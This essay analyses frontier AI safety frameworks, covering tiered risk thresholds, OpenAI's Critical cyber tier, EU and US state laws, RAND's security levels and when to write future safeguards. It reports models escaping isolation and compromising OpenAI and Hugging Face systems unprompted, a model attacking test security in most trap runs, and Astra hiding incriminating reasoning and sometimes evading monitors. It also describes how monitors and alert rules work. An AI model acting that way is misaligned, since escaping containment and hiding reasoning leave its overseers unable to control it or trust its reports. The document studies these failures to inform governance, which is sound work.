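OpenAI's triggers for the Critical tier are fairly specific, but its safeguards column contains little more than an instruction to halt. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted to an online forum in 2025, noted that the company had not yet specified its response to this tier. For the High tier, OpenAI gives examples of safeguards and warns that they are not a definitive checklist.

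Google DeepMind says it may choose specific safeguards only when a model reaches a critical level, because it cannot always anticipate what will suit models beyond the current frontier. It does set a security goal for each level in advance, borrowing the goals from RAND's scale but not the concrete measures RAND listed under them. It expects its own measures to change a lot because the research is still under way. It also calls its level for harmful manipulation exploratory.

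The pause rules differ more. OpenAI promises to stop developing a Critical model if it has not specified safeguards. Google makes no such explicit promise. It requires adequate safeguards against misuse before outside release, but not before further development. It does require adequate security for development to continue, though it can meet that condition without reaching the recommended level if, for example, its security matches what other developers apply to similar models.

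OpenAI can also lower its requirements if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google may simply match other developers, so if several had equally weak security, each could cite the rest to justify its own. OpenAI's rule makes that harder, but would still let it lower its safeguards most of the way to a careless rival's level.

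### How OpenAI filled in its Critical tier

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. Some months later, it had a serious accident during internal tests of hacking ability, which it ran with some safeguards reduced. Its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

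The model that became GPT-6 Astra was not involved, but its test results soon caused concern. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began to monitor all uses of the model as an agent.

OpenAI had also stopped some training because of the accident. Its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the company's latest models intended for release. On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold and many other jobs were waiting for more secure systems, though smaller runs continued.

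By then OpenAI had much more detailed controls than anything in its 2025 policy:

- Software isolates any code that a model writes, and higher-risk work is cut off from the internet.
- Classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators.
- If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is false. Otherwise they are expected to pause the work.

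The monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. Before the accident, OpenAI mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model used tools.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and formally placed the model at Critical four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into a working attack that escaped the browser and ran commands on the computer. It had also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account. This is much clearer evidence than Anthropic had about biological weapons. But part of OpenAI's trigger requires attacks on "many" critical systems, and the company described only a few, so it still had to use some judgement.

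Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on what counts as specifying a safeguard. OpenAI named its first controls on the day it announced that Astra might be Critical, and it stopped the work that did not meet them. If naming those controls was enough, OpenAI had nothing further to halt. But it had never said how complete the specification had to be or whether it had to be public. It also continued some training and testing of the model while staff were working out the standard. OpenAI has not published enough for an outsider to settle the question.

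OpenAI also seems not to have met its own expectation, stated in 2025, that it would update the policy again before any of its models reached Critical. It said on 18 August that it would revise the policy, but the April 2025 version was apparently still current when it released Astra. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety reasoning before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still writing a framework for this.

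The accident improved the tests for the higher tier. OpenAI built a trap from the hardest tasks in the original exercise, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, tried to do so in 56% of runs without production safeguards, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol.

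But one of the new safeguards, reading the model's written reasoning, had already become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, reported that Astra could control its written reasoning better than Sol and was less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Most of the evidence came from tests like this, and Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. Still, a detailed list of safeguards that relied on reading a model's reasoning might go out of date within one or two model generations.

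Isolating untrusted code and restricting network access are ordinary security practice, so OpenAI could probably have required them for Critical models in 2025 without waiting for Astra. The trap test is different because it copied a failure that OpenAI had only just seen.

### The EU's requirement to look one tier ahead

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies to assess and reduce "systemic" risks from the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission gained the power to enforce this duty a year later, and can fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025.

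Under the Code's safety chapter, a signatory must define measurable capability tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must also outline the safeguards needed at each tier and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, but the signatory must explain the assumptions behind it. If tiers do not suit a particular risk, the signatory can use other criteria.

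The Code therefore covers the name, the trigger and a rough version of the safeguards, and leaves the details to the company. Its forecast requirement is unusual among the standards considered here. The Defense Department never had to estimate when the first A1 computer would appear, and doing so might have revealed how small the market would be. A forecast gives an AI developer's staff a date by which the safeguards have to work.

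Earlier drafts went further towards making companies' tiers comparable. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025), a paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, quotes one in which signatories were asked to put their tiers on "a fixed and comparable scale" where possible. The scales in the table above are still far from comparable.

The Code also contains a kind of pause rule. Under METR's (2025) template policy, which is based on the Code, a developer goes ahead with development, release or use only if it deems the risk acceptable. The developer makes that judgement, although the Commission can question it.

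### OpenAI's second set of tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document to meet the legal requirements in Europe and California. It sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control. It has no finished tiers for manipulation, because OpenAI regards the subject as too new and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

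For cyberattacks and weapons, Tiers 2 and 3 in OpenAI's legal document repeat the High and Critical triggers from its voluntary policy almost word for word, but the two documents define harm very differently. The voluntary policy concerns thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal document follows the law and starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which lowers the financial threshold by a factor of at least 100. Either the old triggers were already cautious enough for much smaller disasters, or the new ones come too late for some of the harms the law covers.

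The instruction to halt development does not appear in OpenAI's legal document, which the news site TensorFeed describes as "the subset that the law can actually hold it to". In that document, OpenAI promises not to release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and lists general types of safeguard without assigning them to tiers. OpenAI says the voluntary policy describes practices that go beyond current law and can use its own definitions. That is a reasonable purpose for a second document, but it leaves OpenAI's firmest pause rule in the text that regulators are less able to enforce.

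OpenAI's public summary of what it gives the EU contains no forecast of when a model will reach a tier, though the full version may. Astra's abilities now fit the wording of Tier 3 for cyberattacks, the highest tier. The Code asks developers to define a tier beyond the one their models have reached, so OpenAI will presumably have to write a fourth or explain which other criterion it is using.

### California and New York

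California's Senate Bill 53 was signed on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they apply safeguards. The thresholds may have several tiers, but the law does not require this, or any tier beyond the developer's current models.

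A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Under this rule, a company in Anthropic's position in March 2025 would have to publish its reasons for withdrawing a promise about its next tier, if the promise was in its legal framework and the change counted as material.

The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The rule also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a developer can be fined for continuing to train if it wrote "we will stop training", but probably not if it wrote "we may consider stopping".

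New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, follows the same approach. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework, but they will choose their own tiers.

### Proposals for national rules

Both state laws decide who is covered mainly by size, measured by the computing power used in training and, in California, also by revenue. OpenAI now wants national rules to depend on what models can do. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, a September statement, the company's head of global affairs called on Congress to pass "mandatory, capability-based" safety regulation (Lehane, 2026). OpenAI says it will support state laws until Congress acts.

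OpenAI wants governments to start by requiring the safeguards that most people already agree on, then strengthen the rules as they learn from experience and models improve, rather than have Congress settle everything at once. Aviation regulators took a similar approach to twin-engine aircraft, but they could refuse permission for longer flights until they had written the next set of requirements. Without a similar power, a government may find that models have moved up a tier before it has written the rules for that tier. OpenAI accepts that governments should help to pace development, and promised concrete proposals on this.

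### How assessors scored the policies

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave quotations and suggestions for improvement with each score. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

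The study did not score future tiers separately, but several of its findings are relevant to them. Under the study's standard, developers should specify safeguards in advance, because dangerous abilities may appear before anybody expects them. Most developers promised only to "develop" safeguards. The median score for treating risks, which includes safeguards, was 21%, and the best possible combination reached 54%. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether a future safeguard would be good enough.

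These scores are approximate. The assessors relied on what companies had written and did not check their practices. They acknowledge that scoring is partly subjective and that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their standard came from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, one of the scorers, so a different group might have weighted the criteria differently. The scores also predate Google's version 3.1 and Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite.

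The online review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the lower "tracked" levels and stronger baseline security in Google's later changes. But it criticises the new governance section as thin and argues that Google still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

Pistillo collected earlier criticisms from researchers. Some objected that the top tiers had no upper limit or no definition, and others that readers could interpret phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance" differently. He proposed replacing broad triggers with a standard list of "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills a model needs before it can do something dangerous. To carry out a cyberattack alone, for instance, a model must be able to find a flaw before it can exploit it. Testers could check for each skill separately to see how close a model was to the dangerous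 capability.

A list of the skills a model would need before reaching a future tier would give drafters something to write about that tier while it is still out of reach. This approach depends on knowing which skills are necessary, because a model that could reach the same result by another route might never trigger a warning based on the list. Pistillo wanted industry to start the list and standards bodies to finish it, which would make it comparable across companies but might also make it slow to change.

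### Who should be able to move the line

The case for leaving tiers to developers is that they see the models first and can correct mistakes quickly. NIH's recombinant DNA rules were stuck for two and a half years while the science advanced, and a list of AI controls fixed by law in 2025 could have been out of date by summer 2026. OpenAI changed its monitoring within weeks of an accident. A legislature could not have acted that quickly, although a regulator with power to amend its own rules might have come closer.

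The argument against letting a company change its own safety rules is that it also profits from the changes. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for decisions as important as a pause, often without saying who would make the final decision. Some had weakened their commitments without clear justification. Rules that measure a company's risk against its competitors' could also let standards fall across the industry.

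California's duty to publish reasons partly addresses this, because people can see that a company has changed a rule, but it doesn't let anyone stop the change. The EU's Code goes further because the Commission reads the developer's rules and can ask questions and impose fines. The developer still drafts the tier and is the first to decide whether its model has reached it.

The need for flexibility is a much better reason to delay writing controls than to delay writing triggers. OpenAI wrote its Critical trigger for cybersecurity by April 2025 and applied it unchanged 16 months later, to a model far more capable than any it had when it wrote the trigger. The safeguards it adopted in August 2026 would have been much harder to list in advance. A law that fixed the trigger and the duty to pause, but left the controls to be worked out later, would have required OpenAI to say exactly when the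 pause began and what had to be true before it ended, without stopping the company from doing anything useful that summer.

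## Safeguards that take years to build: protecting AI models from theft by states

Once OpenAI had reason to think Astra belonged in the highest tier, it settled on safeguards for the model in under four weeks. It could move that fast because most of the safeguards were software. Protecting a model from theft by a foreign state may require both a different kind of building and a chip that nobody has designed yet, and a company can't produce those in a month. Developers therefore lose the most on this kind of protection if they wait until a model reaches a higher tier before they prepare.

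### What a thief gains

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief who copies them gets the result of the developer's data, computing and research without paying for that work. RAND (2024) gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen copy, the thief needs only computers and the model's basic design, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. RAND estimates that running the copy costs less than half a cent for about 750 words.

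Most of a released model's safeguards are not in its weights. Classifiers and misuse monitoring run on the developer's own systems, so a thief can run the model without them. Refusal training is part of the weights, but Thiergart (2025) warned in a conference talk, *Security*, that a thief can remove it. A developer that discovers a jailbreak can fix its own product but cannot recall a stolen copy. In 2024, RAND counted one leading model, and possibly a second, that had permanently escaped its developer's control.

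Weights are easier to guard than ideas because they are a very large file that few people need to read directly. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes five similar levels of protection for research know-how, which can leak in a brief conversation. Even if the weights were perfectly protected, a state could still steal the know-how, but it would have to pay for training.

### RAND's five security levels

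RAND interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists and staff at leading AI companies, and defined each level by the attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | What it adds, in general terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Standard commercial products and basic access controls |
| 2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Industry best practice, applied everywhere without gaps |
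| 3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees | Far fewer people and programs with access to the weights; two independent layers of protection |
| 4 | Most routine operations by leading state groups | Critical protections built into hardware; four independent layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights kept on a completely isolated network, except when serving customers; eight independent layers |

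Level 4 is meant to protect against operations that the top states can each mount more than 100 times a year, and Level 5 against the few operations they care about most. The higher levels also disrupt ordinary work more. At Level 4, a company may have to change how it sets up its data centres, and staff lose much more convenience than at Level 3. At Level 5, protection should match what the US government requires for its most secret intelligence, and when a system breaks down, security takes priority over getting it running again.

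RAND's statement that Level 5 was not yet possible is narrower than it sounds, because its researchers left out measures that needed novel research or might prove infeasible. Much of the equipment still had to be developed, probably with help from national security agencies, and serving customers at Level 5 needed more research.

The experts largely agreed about Levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the Level 3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. Such disagreement is probably to be expected about levels at which few private companies have operated, and RAND called its lists benchmarks rather than a standard. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated informally that most leading developers were finishing Level 2 and moving into Level 3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on parts of Level 4. By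 that estimate, anyone drafting Level 5 requirements that year was working at least two levels ahead of most companies.

### How long the steps take

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit led by Lisa Thiergart, is trying to make Level 5 possible by 2028 or 2029. It published the first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). IFP, a US think tank, has published a proposal for a government programme with the same aim, written by people who worked on RAND's levels. Their estimates are rough, and the firmest ones cover the whole job.

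| Step | Why it is slow | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre design | Sealed rooms and shielding have to go into the construction plans | Years (Thiergart and colleagues) |
| Chip design | Makers must add security features before a design goes to the factory | Years (Thiergart and colleagues) |
| Procurement | Contracts must bind suppliers and their subcontractors, and buyers must test samples | Years for hardware (Thiergart and colleagues) |
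| Staffing | Companies need their own vetting and monitoring | No figure; government clearances are "too slow" (Thiergart) |
| Testing | Pilot sites come before full-scale construction | No separate figure |
| Whole programme | Testing the full system has to wait for the building, chips and staff | Two to three years (IFP); three to four, from the Task Force's start in 2025 to its target |

A late start is hard to make up for, and chips are one example. Thiergart and colleagues found that the accelerators on sale, including NVIDIA's Blackwell, fell short of what Level 5 requires. A developer can ask for better ones only while the manufacturer is still designing the next generation. After that, the developer has to wait for the following generation.

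Developers release models much faster than they can build these safeguards. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) describes work across four model releases in a year. At that rate, a three-year security programme spans 12 releases. Many releases are modest updates, but even if only one in four is a major improvement, the developer will release three new generations before the site is ready.

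Thiergart and colleagues regard a company approaching fully automated AI research as the main user of Level 5. Anthropic announced on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for such research. To have Level 5 ready that day, a three-year programme would have had to start in November 2023, two months after Anthropic published its first policy and six months before RAND published the levels. Anthropic recommends only about Level 4 at this threshold, which should take less time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicted that Level 5 would probably come too late for automated research unless something changed, and it was not ready when Anthropic met its threshold.

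### Drafting Level 5 early

The Task Force wants companies to be able to start working at Level 5 within six months of deciding to, though it does not expect them to do so today. At four releases a year, they would wait two releases instead of 12. Companies would have to build the parts that are slow to build before making that decision.

So Thiergart and colleagues chose what to write by how long it takes to build. They drew on more than 100 specialists, and security chiefs from several AI companies contributed, though not all of them necessarily endorse the result. The draft adds to a catalogue of security controls that US agencies already use, and covers only requirements with long lead times. Among them are:

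- a network with no outside connections, inside sealed rooms built to US standards for secret intelligence
- enclosures for the weights, each within a single site, that run only tested and approved software
- a hardware limit on how much data can leave an enclosure
- chips that protect the model even if the computer around them is compromised
- five grades of staff vetting, with unescorted entry only for the top grade, and always in pairs

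The drafters let each company set its own data limit, since the right limit depends on the size of the model. If the weights take up two terabytes and the limit is 100 kilobytes a second, copying them out would take 20 million seconds, or about 230 days. It would take less time if the model were smaller, or if the limit were raised so staff could move more data out for legitimate work. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits, which some thought extremely useful and cheap and others thought ineffective and very disruptive.

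Several bigger questions are open, including whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help and whether anybody can reliably screen incoming data for content meant to corrupt a model. The drafters are also unsure whether long-distance links between sites can ever be safe enough. If not, staff would have to carry large transfers on encrypted drives, and training one model across several sites might become impractical, which matters to a company deciding now where to build. Measures aimed specifically at AI systems that work against their own developers will have to wait for a later version.

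The drafters also let companies decide which models need Level 5. OpenAI did the reverse with its Critical tier in 2025, defining when a model reaches that tier but not the controls it would then need.

IFP proposes to deal with some of the uncertainty by building in stages. A feasibility study would come first, then small pilot sites that run models but do not train them, and then full-scale sites, owned by the government and costing tens of billions of dollars. A pilot site could also house a model in an emergency if the model's importance became clear only after training. IFP doubts that companies will pay for this themselves, because they bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft and fear falling behind rivals who spend less. On a smaller scale, Thiergart's team is already building mock Level 5 data centres in coordination with leading developers, according to MATS, a training programme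 for AI safety researchers.

### Anthropic's security projects

Anthropic has set research goals in the same area, and its *Previous goals* (2026) records how they changed. In February 2026 the company promised to start one to three "moonshot" projects by 1 April, and it chose two. One was a very small mock-up of a research environment under extreme security, to find out how much the security would slow people down. The other was a way to check that an output came from a particular set of weights, which would help reveal whether somebody had tampered with a model.

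The first stage of the mock-up, an inventory of components with rough costs and timelines, was due on 15 May. Ten days before that, Anthropic moved the deadline to 30 September so the people involved could work on ordinary security. Early discussions had also made the company sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, by which time powerful AI might exist.

In October, Anthropic judged that it had broadly achieved both goals. Staff had built prototype environments, tested real workloads in them and begun to put controls from the inventory into production. Anthropic planned to run models in isolated environments in the near future, which suggests that the scepticism in May had eased. But it had not focused on physical security for these environments, which was part of the original goal and includes some of the slowest items in the Task Force's draft. Its public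 update gives no costs or timelines. The checking method was running on live systems, where a related measure had caught one harmless fault.

The ordinary security work has a later deadline. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to complete a strong majority of a long list of improvements by 1 July 2027, nearly eight months after it declared that the automated-research threshold had been met.

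### The case against distant targets

An engineer who spends a month building an isolated network can't spend that month on routine improvements that would stop more common attackers. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, worried that the company had already made a similar mistake with the ASL-3 security standard. He thought the standard had usefully sped up the company's security work. But staff concentrated on a few measures for protecting weights, especially the limit on outgoing data, and may have neglected the "unsexy" work of fixing many small weaknesses.

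Staff also disagreed about the goal. Some thought even skilled employees with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower bar in mind, which he thought Anthropic probably met even without the data limit. He concluded that a company should set ambitious but achievable goals, and compared this to a runner who goes faster chasing a personal record than a world record.

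His account supports only part of the argument. ASL-3 was the next tier up, so the trouble there came from a narrow focus and an unclear goal, and had little to do with how far off the tier was. He said staff could see no good place to start on the standards beyond ASL-3, which is a different problem from putting too much effort into them. In May 2026, Anthropic moved people from the long-range project to ordinary security work, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right. This evidence covers one company and comes largely from someone who wanted the policy changed, so we can't conclude much from it.

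RAND advises companies to get one security level working well before they invest in the next, because costs rise steeply. But a company that has to climb several levels within a few years should identify the measures that cannot be rushed and start them in parallel. Reaching Level 5 also requires the routine work, because each level includes all the controls of the levels below and strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another.

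The two kinds of work still compete for some of the same people. An isolated research network takes a lot of security engineers' time. Choosing a site or writing security requirements into a chip contract should take much less, and these are the steps a company most needs to start early. Anthropic added data-centre security to its list of improvements in October because it was building more of its own sites. If the plans for those sites leave out the sealed rooms and shielding, the company will not be able to add them quickly when a model needs them.

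## How much of the next tier to specify in advance

A drafter who writes a whole tier at once, early or late, will get the timing of some part wrong. Architects have to put sealed rooms into a building's plans years before anyone uses them, but most of the exact test figures Anthropic wrote in 2023 lasted less than two years. Lawyers, economists and historians of technology have long studied whether to decide now or later, mostly on other subjects, and their work helps in deciding which parts of a tier to write first.

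### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule, because the legislature settles its content beforehand. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard in this legal sense, because a court supplies the content after the event. (A graded safety standard, such as the biosafety levels, can contain both.)

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argued that rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to use, because each person has to work out what a court would decide and the court then has to decide it. If a rule costs 100 more to write than a standard but saves 5 each time somebody applies it, it recovers the extra cost after 20 uses. Exact rules therefore made more sense for twin-engine flights than for A1, which had only four evaluations.

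Kaplow added that people are more likely to act as the law intends if they can easily find out what it requires before they act. For catastrophic risks, this effect on compliance probably matters more than the cost of drafting, since no later ruling can recall an escaped virus or a stolen model.

He also separated how detailed a law is from when it gets its content. A rule can be one line long, and a standard can become very detailed once enough courts have applied it. The Orange Book looked like a set of rules, but it needed so much interpretation that manufacturers had the expense of detailed rules without the certainty.

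*From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, applies this distinction to the most advanced AI. It recommends that governments start mainly with broad principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. The law would probably gain more rules over time. The right amount of detail can differ between requirements, and some requirements could be rules from the start.

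The plan depends on close oversight. Without it, the developer decides what the principle requires. Anthropic's policy already works roughly this way, since the company itself judges whether its argument for safety is strong enough.

### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to develop a piece of land when the development would be irreversible and its consequences are uncertain. An owner who waits can still build next year, so waiting has an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the decision is irreversible, its consequences are uncertain, and there is a chance to learn more.

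Suppose a company must choose between two designs for a secure building. Each costs 10, each is equally likely to be the right one, and experts will know which in a year. If the company builds today, it spends 10 now and has an even chance of spending another 10 to replace the wrong building, for an expected total of 15. If it waits, it spends 10. Waiting therefore saves an expected 5, minus whatever the company loses by going without a secure building for a year.

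People on both sides of the timing dispute can use this argument. The OECD notes that money spent on an investment or a policy may be as impossible to recover as a lost benefit. An opponent of early controls can cite money spent on the wrong building, and a supporter can cite stolen model weights. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a mathematical model of regulation, makes the supporter's point about the technology itself. If a regulator holds back its development or use now, society can still halt it later if it proves too dangerous.

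But delaying a rule is different from delaying the activity it governs. In Arrow and Fisher's problem, an owner who waits leaves the land alone, whereas an AI company that puts off writing its next tier usually goes on training models. Its delay keeps the drafters' options open but may reduce the public's. The argument for waiting fully applies only if work stops at the edge of the tier until the rules exist. Airlines, for example, could not fly twin-engine aircraft more than 120 minutes from an airport until the FAA had written the rules for 180 minutes.

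In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) identified another limit, Arrow and Fisher's assumption that information arrives with time whether or not anybody develops the land. Some knowledge about future tiers does arrive this way, for instance when an outside researcher publishes a better way to measure what a model can do. But much of it comes only from working at those tiers, just as people learn how a suit laboratory fails in daily use only by running one.

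People learn little of this second kind by waiting, but learning it by working at the tier without rules puts others at risk. The best alternative is to practise in conditions that resemble the higher tier without its full danger, as Detrick did when it re-enacted a spill. A pilot data centre could serve a similar purpose.

### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), which Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. He argued that early on, when people can still control a technology, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, control has become "costly and slow".

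His main remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. He wanted decision-makers to look for mistakes continually, keep several technical options open, and choose options with a low "control cost", meaning the cost of correcting a mistaken decision. When that cost is unknown in advance, he advised choosing the option with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if it fails. He was wary of projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure.

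A data centre built to resist theft by the strongest states has all four features. Collingridge's advice therefore conflicts with the case for starting construction early, because the safeguards that need the most time are also the ones a company would most regret getting wrong. A company can reduce the conflict by building in stages, as IFP proposes, and stopping at any stage if the design looks mistaken.

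Collingridge also thought that competition makes mistakes harder to correct, because rivals put all their effort into improving the same design and stop exploring others. He was less clear about who should correct a decision than about what makes it correctable. Genus and Stirling fault him for not explaining how to identify the people a technology affects or give them real influence.

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson examined the dilemma against several decades of later experience and found it real but less disabling than its starkest versions suggest. In nuclear power and civil aviation, engineers could not reliably calculate the chance of rare, complicated failures. But the risks were concentrated in a few facilities or in standardised aircraft, all run by competent organisations, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety in principle. Engineers could therefore build in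 several layers of protection, some perhaps excessive.

Parson saw recombinant DNA as a more extreme case. Scientists knew even less about the hazard, but governments paid for much of the research and could set conditions on it. He acknowledged that the good outcome might have been luck.

AI shares some of the features that helped with reactors, since a few skilled companies train the largest models at a limited number of sites. But Parson listed AI among the technologies too loosely bounded to control easily, and the leading developers do not depend on research grants.

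For such cases, Parson advised adopting controls before knowledge is adequate, even if this means controlling too much, as long as regulators can tighten or loosen them later. He would also let technical bodies decide more of the detail. He acknowledged that this would shift some power from elected bodies to experts and raise questions about accountability.

### Planned adaptation

A control that regulators can loosen is useful only if someone later reviews it. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for US programmes that do this deliberately. To qualify, a programme had to commit in advance to re-evaluating a policy from scratch and make an organised effort to gather new evidence for that purpose.

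McCray and colleagues examined 32 initiatives, mostly in environmental, health and safety regulation, and only five qualified. Six of the others were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, but the researchers could not confirm that any of these reviews had happened. Some agencies had changed rules without collecting new evidence. The highway safety agency had published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no rule that had changed as a result.

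Their best example was the Environmental Protection Agency's limits on air pollution. Congress requires the agency to review each limit every five years. The agency has missed that schedule and started several reviews only after opponents sued. Even so, it had revised its limit on airborne particles three times since 1980. At first it measured all suspended particles. When studies linked the smaller ones most strongly to illness, it kept the limit's purpose but improved the measurement, switching to particles under 10 micrometres across and later adding a limit for those under 2.5.

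Congress also funded extra research on particles, timed for the coming reviews. McCray and colleagues think planned reviews create demand for such research. Few people will fund work on a question the authorities consider settled.

In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence work somewhat separately from the people who change the rule. For example, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents but does not certify aircraft. Congress made it independent in 1975, after critics alleged that the FAA and others had resisted its advice about faulty cargo doors on the DC-10.

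Agencies seldom set up such arrangements themselves, and they had defensible reasons. A rule that may soon be relaxed is hard to enforce, frequent reversals make an agency look weak, and agencies barely have the resources to write new rules, let alone reopen old ones.

McCray and colleagues found their cases partly through informal enquiries, so five out of 32 is not a reliable success rate. Still, so few successes make a bare promise of review look weak. Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4 and OpenAI's expectation that it would update its policy before a model reached Critical have the same weakness, because nobody outside either company could make it follow through.

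### A simple model, with invented numbers

The following model is only an illustration. It compares writing a rule for a future tier now with writing it later, using four quantities:

- *s* is the chance that a rule written now proves wrong.
- *R* is the cost of replacing a wrong rule, including any equipment bought because of it.
- *q* is the chance that the tier arrives sooner than anyone can build new safeguards.
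- *D* is the loss if it does.

If the drafter writes the rule later, the expected loss is *qD*. If the drafter writes it now and it is right, the safeguards are ready and there is no loss. If it is wrong, which has probability *s*, the drafter loses *R* replacing it and still faces the expected loss of *qD*, because in this model a wrong rule protects no one. The expected loss from writing now is therefore *s*(*R* + *qD*).

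Writing now is cheaper when *s*(*R* + *qD*) is less than *qD*, which simplifies to:

*sR* < (1 − *s*)*qD*

The left side is the expected cost of replacing a bad rule, and the right side is the expected loss that a good early rule prevents. The table applies this to two invented cases, both with *R* = 10 and *D* = 100.

| Case | *s* | *q* | *sR* | (1 − *s*)*qD* | Cost of writing now | Cost of writing later | Better choice |
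|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 10 | Defer |
| Secure facility | 0.3 | 0.6 | 3 | 42 | 21 | 60 | Specify now |

The drafters would probably get the tests wrong if they wrote them in advance, and they could write new ones quickly if the tier came early. They have a better idea of what facility they need, but much less chance of building it in time.

The result for the facility is more robust than the result for the tests. The facility's replacement cost would have to rise from 10 to 140, more than the loss it is meant to prevent, before deferral became the better choice. Replacing a set of tests should cost much less than replacing a building, and if *R* for the tests is 2, writing them now becomes slightly better than deferring, at a cost of 1.6 versus 2. Rules that cost little to replace may therefore be worth writing early even if most of them turn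 out wrong.

The example also shows why it helps to decide separately when to write each part of a tier. If the two losses are separate and add up, the total loss is 37 for writing everything now, 70 for writing everything later, and 31 for specifying the facility now and deferring the tests.

### What the model omits

In the model, the rule is equally strict whether the drafter writes it now or later. In practice, the company may be drafting it, and by the later date it will know what each version would cost. It then has a reason to choose a weaker version, and it usually knows more about its costs than any regulator who might object. The loss from deferral is therefore greater than *qD*, although a company can also write a weak rule early, hoping to prevent a stricter one.

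The model also assumes that people will follow the rule. If everyone expects the company to drop it when the tier arrives, suppliers and staff have less reason to prepare. *Technology Speed Limits* addresses the related problem of whether a regulator's plan is "time-consistent", meaning that the regulator would still want to carry it out when the moment came. The paper proves that, in its model, an adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent method that works regardless of how the company learns or what it prefers.

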